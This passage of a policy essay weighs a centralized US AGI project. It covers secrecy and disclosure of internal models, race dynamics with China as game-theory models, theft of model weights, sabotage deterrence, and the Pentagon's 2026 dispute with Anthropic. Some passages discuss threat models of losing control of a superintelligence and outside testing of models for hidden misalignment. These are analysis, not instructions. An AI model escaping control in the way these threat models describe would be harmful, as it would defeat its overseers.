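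Withholding the method still allowed an outside check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The Centre's technology chief then told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public could therefore learn that the danger was real from someone other than the companies that had found it.

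It is harder to say whether the government should have kept the existence of the weaknesses secret for as long as it did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, so each month without a warning may have added to what they can eventually read. But an earlier warning would have shown those adversaries that the weaknesses were worth searching for. Outsiders can't properly weigh these two risks because the companies have not said when they discovered the weaknesses.

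The warnings were also confusing. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a separate, purely theoretical attack on the newer standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. This was partly due to poor coordination, but people will also guess when officials announce a danger and won't say what it threatens.

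VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it hidden. He approves of how the government handled the encryption problem, and the NSA may well be the agency best able to test these models. Still, the arrangement is close to what Kokotajlo predicted, with company leaders and a few executive branch officials deciding what happens to systems that hardly anyone else knows about. If officials block a model in secret, outsiders can't tell whether they did so because the model was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the President.

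Secrecy puts even persistent members of Congress at a disadvantage. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators demanded answers about industry influence on a federal AI framework that the administration had not released. They could ask about the framework because the President had signed a public order calling for it, but they could not have done the same for a model whose existence was secret.

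### What Kokotajlo would disclose

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, which a thief could use directly, and for methods that would help a rival or an attacker. It is weaker for capabilities. Announcing that a model can do something helps rivals by showing them that it is possible, but doesn't show them how. The Soviet example also supports Kokotajlo's expectation that China will find out anyway. Not every rival has good spies, though, and Germany and Japan apparently failed to learn much about the bomb.

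Safety arguments should help a competitor least of all, since they are a developer's reasons for thinking its system is under control. A government has good reason to hide a particular military operation, but much less reason to hide the rules on who may give the AI orders and whether it may be used against domestic opponents.

These categories overlap in practice. A report showing that a model can break a cipher might reveal how to break it, and a safety argument about biological weapons might include the questions that nearly got a dangerous answer from a model. Developers would have to remove some details, and an independent reviewer would have to check that they weren't also removing details that were merely embarrassing.

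Kokotajlo first proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and say that doing so would be unsafe and unethical. He would then add voluntary commitments and government rules. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its internal systems' best results on every capability of interest. It would also keep an up-to-date safety case, which explains to the public why the company believes it is not endangering them. Employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission.

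His most ambitious proposal is to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model that a company uses internally. They would question the models over a monitored connection, without receiving the weights. He estimates that his measures together would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into examining the safety arguments and looking for misalignment. If each researcher independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting a hidden flaw, thirty people inside a project would have about a 3% chance of finding it, and ten thousand researchers would almost certainly find it. As with outside auditors, shared blind spots would reduce the benefit, because researchers who can only question a model would all miss a flaw visible only in its internal workings.

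Giving ten thousand researchers access creates a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service could surely place somebody among them. That person could ask the model for help with an attack or collect its answers to train an imitation. Monitoring would catch some of this. For a model that can find flaws in the world's encryption, a few hundred vetted researchers would be more sensible, even though they would find less. Kokotajlo is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of remedies.

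State law requires only a small part of what Kokotajlo wants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. It protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or within the company, but gives them no general right to criticize a safety case in public. The rule closest to his concern about unreleased systems requires developers to send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires companies to publish the capabilities of their internal models or let outside researchers use them.

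California also lets developers black out passages to protect national security, an exception that could cover much of a defense project's work. A state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, so these disclosure duties would probably no longer apply if the government took over the companies' AGI work and ran it directly.

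## Whether one project would reduce racing, theft and war

A single project might be worth the risk to checks on power if it greatly reduced the other dangers of AGI. Advocates hope it would end reckless competition among American companies, protect model weights from spies, and keep the United States far enough ahead of China to take its time over safety. Critics answer that it could provoke China into racing harder or attacking.

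### Competition at home and with China

The most plausible benefit is less racing within the US, since a single project would have no American rival. Hadshar and Davidson accept this in the Forethought note but expect the benefit to be modest. Teams inside the project could still race one another, competition also encourages companies to publish safety research, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. They think such regulation is feasible, but anyone who expects Congress never to pass it should see more benefit in a merger than they do.

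A country that is far ahead can stop to fix safety problems without being overtaken, and pooling the companies' chips should put the United States further ahead of China. Going faster now could therefore let it go more slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable.

But China could pool its resources too. If the United States were 12 months from AGI and China were 18, the US lead would be 6 months. A US merger that cut the American time by a quarter, to 9 months, would increase the lead to 9 months. If China then merged its own developers and also saved a quarter, it would need 13.5 months, and the lead would fall to 4.5. Equal proportional gains would therefore leave the United States with less time to pause than it had before either merger.

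Hadshar and Davidson list other ways the plan could fail. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the project to the public as a race against China would also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. Their best guess is that centralizing would intensify the race with China.

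That guess is more worrying if China is not yet racing. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China. They think Beijing might feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold. A federal program created to win a race would presumably persuade Beijing more than talk would. But their evidence about China comes from its public conduct, so they could have missed a secret program.

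### Theft of model weights

Fewer projects mean fewer places to steal from. If each of three companies independently has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project with equally good defenses would have a 20% chance, and it should be able to afford better defenses and get help from the government's security services.

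However, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more determined attacks, and earlier, before its defenses are ready. In the example, merging would still reduce the risk of theft unless being the only target pushed the project's risk above 49%. A theft would also be worse, because a spy inside the merged project might get everything the three companies had known instead of one company's work. A very large project also has more employees to bribe and more buildings to guard. Instead of merging the companies, the government could provide or require strong security at several of them, and they would have a commercial reason to comply.

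Hadshar and Davidson do not reach a firm conclusion about theft, but they think a merger is more likely to protect model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China. Better defenses would stop most thieves, but China has some of the best spies and would have the most to gain from stealing from a project built to beat it. This weakens Aschenbrenner's security argument, because he worried most about theft by Chinese intelligence.

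### How a race could lead to war or loss of control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They say these assumptions also imply that a race would bring a serious risk of war and of losing control of the AI, as well as a danger to democracy at home.

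The argument about war is simple. If American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has to stop it before it is finished. Chinese leaders might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, betting that the United States would not answer a limited strike with a full nuclear one. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, none of them attractive:

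- China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might hide its progress, but the project's construction, supply chains and use of electricity would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

Theft of the research would let China erase the American lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. Better protection, supposedly a central project's great advantage, could therefore make war more likely. Putting the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in one attack. Partial theft might avoid both outcomes by leaving China behind but not desperate.

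Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Yet they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think the danger would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also cause an unplanned war. Military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and because AI is harder to count than missiles, both sides might expect to win.

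Their essay argues from history and theory and does not estimate how likely any of this is. Other specialists disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

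Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply that it would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. The sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage would leave very little time to invent and test ways of controlling the AI. A race would shorten that time further by drawing people and chips away from safety research.

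Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the country would reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They say he also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

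### The trust dilemma

If a race is this dangerous, each country should prefer that neither races, and should race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this trust dilemma with the payoffs below. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman print the two mixed outcomes the other way round, as 2, 0 in the top row and 0, 2 in the bottom row. Their table describes a trust dilemma only if each pair lists the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.

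Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back earns the United States 10 if China does the same and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10*p*. Racing earns it 2 if China holds back and 1 if China races, for an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better on average if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. On these numbers, even a fairly unreliable inspection system would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

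The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward is *T* instead of 2, the chance of Chinese restraint must exceed 1/(11 − *T*) for restraint to be the better choice. When *T* is 9, the threshold is 50%. Once *T* is above 10, no amount of trust is enough. If *T* is 12, for example, a state gets 12 instead of 10 by racing against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that also races. Racing is then always the better choice, although both states would prefer 10 each to the 1 each they end up with. Many advocates of racing see the situation as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

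The other doubtful number is the 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman say that being at an enemy's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state, yet they score it only one point below a joint race. If that outcome is worth −20, with *T* back at 2, holding back is better only when 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 21/29, or about 72%. A state that fears domination therefore needs far better evidence that its rival will hold back, though this fear doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

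### When racing is worth the risk

The payoffs in the trust dilemma are only illustrations. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out what the choice depends on in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI, gaining *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. Each country can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger. The countries have equal chances of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the other has a lower probability of winning, *x*.

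Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they can cooperate, but a joint race is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 20%. The gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the countries will cooperate only if each puts the danger above 24. If pooling chips made acceleration more effective and cut *x* to 5%, the gain would rise to 36, and each country would have to put the danger above 36 before they cooperated. A national project could therefore increase the temptation to race even if it didn't change anyone's view of the risks.

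Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the dangers and have some way to coordinate. They do not estimate how large *c* is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that including cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

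*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, offers a simpler test in which restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make racing against a restrained rival unattractive. If disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, the chance has to reach 50%. One reader replied that leaders might value winning far more than this suggests, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

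These models treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead, which makes its model more useful for judging a project meant to lengthen the American lead. In the model, a state can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause, which slows it down but makes its AI safe. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and measures the harm from a disaster, *C*, against the benefit of a safe win, which it sets at 1.

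A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least

*W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L* / 0.15 − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all), and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B* (unrelated to the RAND study's *B*) is the boost from racing, equal to 0.15 divided by the degree of technological uncertainty. With equal capabilities, a winner-takes-all prize and uncertainty of 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives about 8.9 as the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, the outcome depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

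Suppose that *C* is 2 and one state pulls ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's capability. When the two were level, they could have agreed to pause. With this lead, the formulas predict that the leader pauses and the other state races. The leader expects to win anyway and mainly wants to avoid a disaster, whereas the trailing state will almost certainly lose unless it races. By racing, the trailing state wins about 38% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and none if both pause.

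This model therefore supports both Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead can let the leading state pause without being overtaken and his critics' claim that it can provoke the state that is behind. Whether a longer lead is safer depends on whether the states would otherwise have raced or paused together.

The model is too simple to support many more conclusions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only two states, one decision and two options, and that it ends as soon as one state wins. In their "moratorium", one state still wins when both pause, and there is no risk. This represents perfectly safe development better than it represents a ban, and nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence with perfect safety.

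They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing scientists' open letters, polls, and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence about the people who would now decide. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Sabotage by a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disable the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing its data centers. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. It proposes that governments use the threat to create stability by saying in advance what they would not tolerate,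 escalating step by step, and letting others see enough of their own work to be reassured. An American crash program in secret, fortified sites would work against this, because rivals could see too little to be reassured.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat would work. They point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, so China would not know when to act. The United States also might not believe that China would act at all. US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. The United States could also refuse to give in, harden its data centers and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but it would preserve the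 chance of a decisive American victory.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that there is a usable line for deterrence, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They say data centers for the most advanced AI are too big and too hot to hide easily underground. Sabotage, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can work even if nobody knows who did it. The line may be harder to see than they suggest, because AI research could be automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think today's use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of that automation.

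Two other objections concern whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis warns that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that even a country determined to race would have to divert money from research to defense.

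Their best reply is that racing itself creates many of these dangers, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. Sabotage would be an unreliable way to keep the peace, as the objections show, but a frightened rival might still try it. An attack that failed or was based on bad intelligence could start a war as easily as one that worked.

### The case for racing anyway

Distrust of China is the best reason to race. If the Chinese government would break an agreement as soon as it could, American restraint would give an authoritarian state a permanent advantage. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a country could rationally race while fearing the technology. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, and that this will end in either Chinese domination or loss of control, which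 they consider equally bad. By their estimates, racing would halve the risk.

The comparison leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and holding back would be slightly safer. So the case for racing depends on China being both likely to cheat and unlikely to attack. Both could be true, since a government might expect to get away with cheating but not with bombing a nuclear power.

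Verification might reduce the distrust. Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which are visible in satellite images. But those images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden system or to answer customers' questions. On-site inspectors might be able to find out, but they might also learn military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this conflict between openness and security is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman would reduce it by keeping the largest training centers separate from computers that run military AI.

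They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections might therefore provide safety for years, but not permanently. And if a short lead is decisive, discovering a violation late is little better than not discovering it. A President who thought Chinese domination as bad as the outcome scored −20 in the earlier example would need to be 72% sure of Chinese restraint, and could reasonably be less sure than that.

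But someone can accept this whole argument and still oppose a merger, because the United States could race with several companies, guard each of them closely and pay for more chips. A single project would add speed only if the gains from pooling computing power outweighed the added bureaucracy and lost inventiveness, and it would give China a clearer target. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI more resilient and preparing defenses against an adversary's AI, rather than winning the race or slowing it. This seems easier with several developers than with one.

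Rival governments can cooperate in some ways without trusting each other. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A central project could likewise share its safety research if its secrecy rules allowed it.

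## Government control of AI companies without nationalization

The arguments about racing, theft and war matter less if a single project is going to happen anyway. In an appendix to Forethought's note, Hadshar and Davidson discuss three reasons to think it will: training will become too expensive for more than one developer, one developer will pull irreversibly ahead, or the government will take over for the sake of national security. They don't think a single project is certain, but they agree that if it were, it would be better to start early on a good one.

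Rising costs won't necessarily leave only one developer, because two can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of training and prices don't fall too far. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that one developer might be more efficient, because it would avoid duplicate spending, but argue that free markets don't always produce the most efficient arrangement.

Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that automated research could give one company a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, but they think good regulation could make the risk very low. Regulators could supervise how the leader trains and uses its AI, and make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power behind its best one. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms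 as if they were extra chips.)

The rule about weights would still work if progress sped up. Rivals can buy a model that is a year behind if the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold in a year, or a month behind if it grows tenfold in a month. At the faster pace, a rule that let the leader wait six months before selling would allow a millionfold gap in effective computing power.

These remedies all require a government that can monitor what happens inside a company, and the last requires one that can force the company to sell its model weights, its most valuable property, to competitors. A government with these powers would have a great deal of control over AI without any merger. Selling the weights to several buyers would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

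On national security, Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government can get heavily involved through defense contracts and partnerships with private companies. This is a good answer to the claim that centralization is inevitable, but it won't reassure people worried about executive power, because a President with enough influence over each of five companies might not need to merge them.

### Soft nationalization

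The researchers who proposed the term "soft nationalization" for AI in 2024 expected the government to gain control gradually. They thought a forced merger was unlikely because the industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and companies such as Google had built their long-term plans around their models. They predicted that Washington would use milder measures as its security concerns grew, and would take over companies only as a last resort.

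One analysis lists thirteen groups of measures, many with precedents, that the US government could use to control AI companies without nationalizing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. The government could place officials inside AI companies, require security clearances for researchers, license large training runs, ration chips or classify research. It could also acquire a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

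Individually, many of these measures look like ordinary regulation, and one reader objected that "soft nationalization" was too strong a term for things like government contracts. They become more powerful in combination. Suppose a company needs official approval for each large training run, clearances for the staff who work on it, and a license for each major customer. It would still have private shareholders and its own board, but it would need the government's permission for what it built, who built it and who used it. Officials could also use one power as leverage in a dispute over another. For example, if a company resisted them over a customer, they might delay its staff's clearances.

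The scenarios invented to illustrate this idea began with limits on researchers' travel in 2027 and put officials on company boards after 2029. A serious confrontation came sooner, in early 2026. It also differed from the scenarios in that a federal judge found that the government had used its powers to punish a company for criticizing it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

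Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

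On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

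Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within days, agencies outside the dispute began to comply, including the Treasury, a housing finance regulator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS" (the President).

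Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| Government action | Legal basis | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to every agency to stop using Claude | Trump named no statute | Judge Lin blocked it as unlawful retaliation |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth had no statutory authority, according to Lin | Lin blocked it |
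| Exclusion from national security systems | A procurement law from 2010 | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | A supply chain security law from 2018 | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Compelled supply without restrictions | The Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened this but chose the designation instead |

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Congress wrote the 2010 law to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the Pentagon's instructions had described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and notify Congress. Hegseth wrote to the relevant committees but did not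 mention which less intrusive measures he had considered.

The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Two days after writing the memo, its author emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said the two sides were "very close". By April, White House officials were discussing how they might work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

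The ruling gives companies limited protection. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that the President lacked the power to order agencies to stop using a product, finding that the company had not done enough to prove it. She objected to the order's motive and the lack of a fair procedure. An administration that gave proper notice, prepared a careful justification first and did not express its anger on social media would be much harder to defeat in court.

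The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the 2018 law and upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

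According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's lack of trust in the supplier, might be enough to justify the designation. But every advanced model is somewhat unpredictable. Under that reasoning, whether a supplier is banned would depend largely on whether officials trust it, and they may distrust a company because it has criticized them.

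Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its October 13 request for a rehearing by the full court. It says the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

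Even if Anthropic wins, the 2018 designation will have been in force for most of a year. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. Courts often defer to the government in wartime, so a company is least likely to get quick relief from them then, when the government most wants its technology.

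The Pentagon's defenders have a serious argument about democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, responded to Lin's ruling by saying that a company embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Amodei, and if Congress dislikes a lawful form of surveillance, it can prohibit it. This is a good reason to replace a supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does little to justify stopping a company that makes Army truck parts from using Claude in its accounting department.

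### Research programs, early access and government shares

Other federal involvement in AI has been less confrontational. Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department is combining its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training models and automating research, and AI companies take part by agreement. The mission is not a program to build AGI, though it has been compared with the Manhattan Project. It relies on the President's authority over an existing department and on funding that Congress can end. It gives the President more AI resources but no control over the companies' own models.

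A June 2026 executive order provides for companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release. Companies can legally decline, but they now make that choice knowing what happened to Anthropic. VandeHei has also reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If a company delays a model after a private conversation with officials, it may have no formal decision to appeal, and the public may never learn of the conversation.

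Government ownership of shares would be more visible. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported in June that Trump had hinted at support for taking stakes in the leading AI companies. David Sacks, his former AI czar, opposed the idea and warned against nationalization. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger transfer of shares. According to Fortune (2026), his bill would make OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay a one-time 50% tax in shares to a public fund. Americans would get voting rights, board representation and eventually payments.

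A fund with large stakes in all three companies could encourage them to coordinate without merging them. If the President appointed the fund's managers, he could gain influence over several rivals at once, whereas managers chosen independently of him might be a new check on both him and the companies. The fund's votes would also count for more at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary voting power would amount to only about 25% of the vote on most matters because of the founders' special share, unless the law overrode it.

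Government shareholding could also give AI companies influence over the government. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that AI companies might accept government shareholding because they expect to gain more from favorable policies than they lose in stock. A government that owned a large part of the industry would have a financial reason not to regulate it strictly.

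In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and prepare options for managing superintelligence, including potential nationalization. The bill would not itself take over any company. A takeover would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, nevertheless told an interviewer that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). He said he had been warning other executives for six months, so he may have been trying to alarm them into changing their behavior.

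### How events compare with Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right. He correctly expected national security officials to take a much closer interest in the companies. He also wrote that the companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge, and he had reason to use the quotation marks. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how little choice a formally private company might have.

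In early December 2026, however, the leading companies were still competing, and Congress had not created a national project. Aschenbrenner imagined a sudden shock that would lead Congress to spend trillions of dollars on a joint effort. Trump has instead acted mostly on his own, through executive orders, purchasing rules and threats. The main public fight has been over who decides what the government may do with AI, a question Aschenbrenner gave less attention than the theft of model weights.

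### Informal pressure and a project created by law

The government is in some ways harder to hold to account when it pressures companies informally than when it runs a project under its own statute. Congress can require such a project to have a Senate-confirmed director, regular reports and an inspector general, and critics can see if the law leaves these out. When a company gives in to pressure, the only trace may be a changed clause in a contract that the public never sees. The company has little reason to sue, and people whose data the government searches may not know that it is using AI to do so. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the objections Anthropic raised.

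Government threats can work even when they are illegal. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Suppose a company in the same position expects to lose $3 billion and thinks it has an 80% chance of getting a court to stop the measures in time. Its expected loss from refusing is still $600 million, six times the annual revenue it would have lost by walking away from the contract at the start.

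But pressure gives the President less power than a national project would. Trump could not dismiss Anthropic's managers or decide what model they trained next, but if the project were under the executive branch, he could probably do both, directly or through an appointee. A statute would not guarantee accountability either. The 2024 commission's proposal would have left most of the important choices to the executive branch, and most members of Congress did not know they were paying for the atomic bomb. A national project created by such a vague law would be worse than the pressure of 2026, because the President would control far more and explain just as little. A carefully written law might be better than a series of private understandings, though the consequences would be more serious if its safeguards failed.

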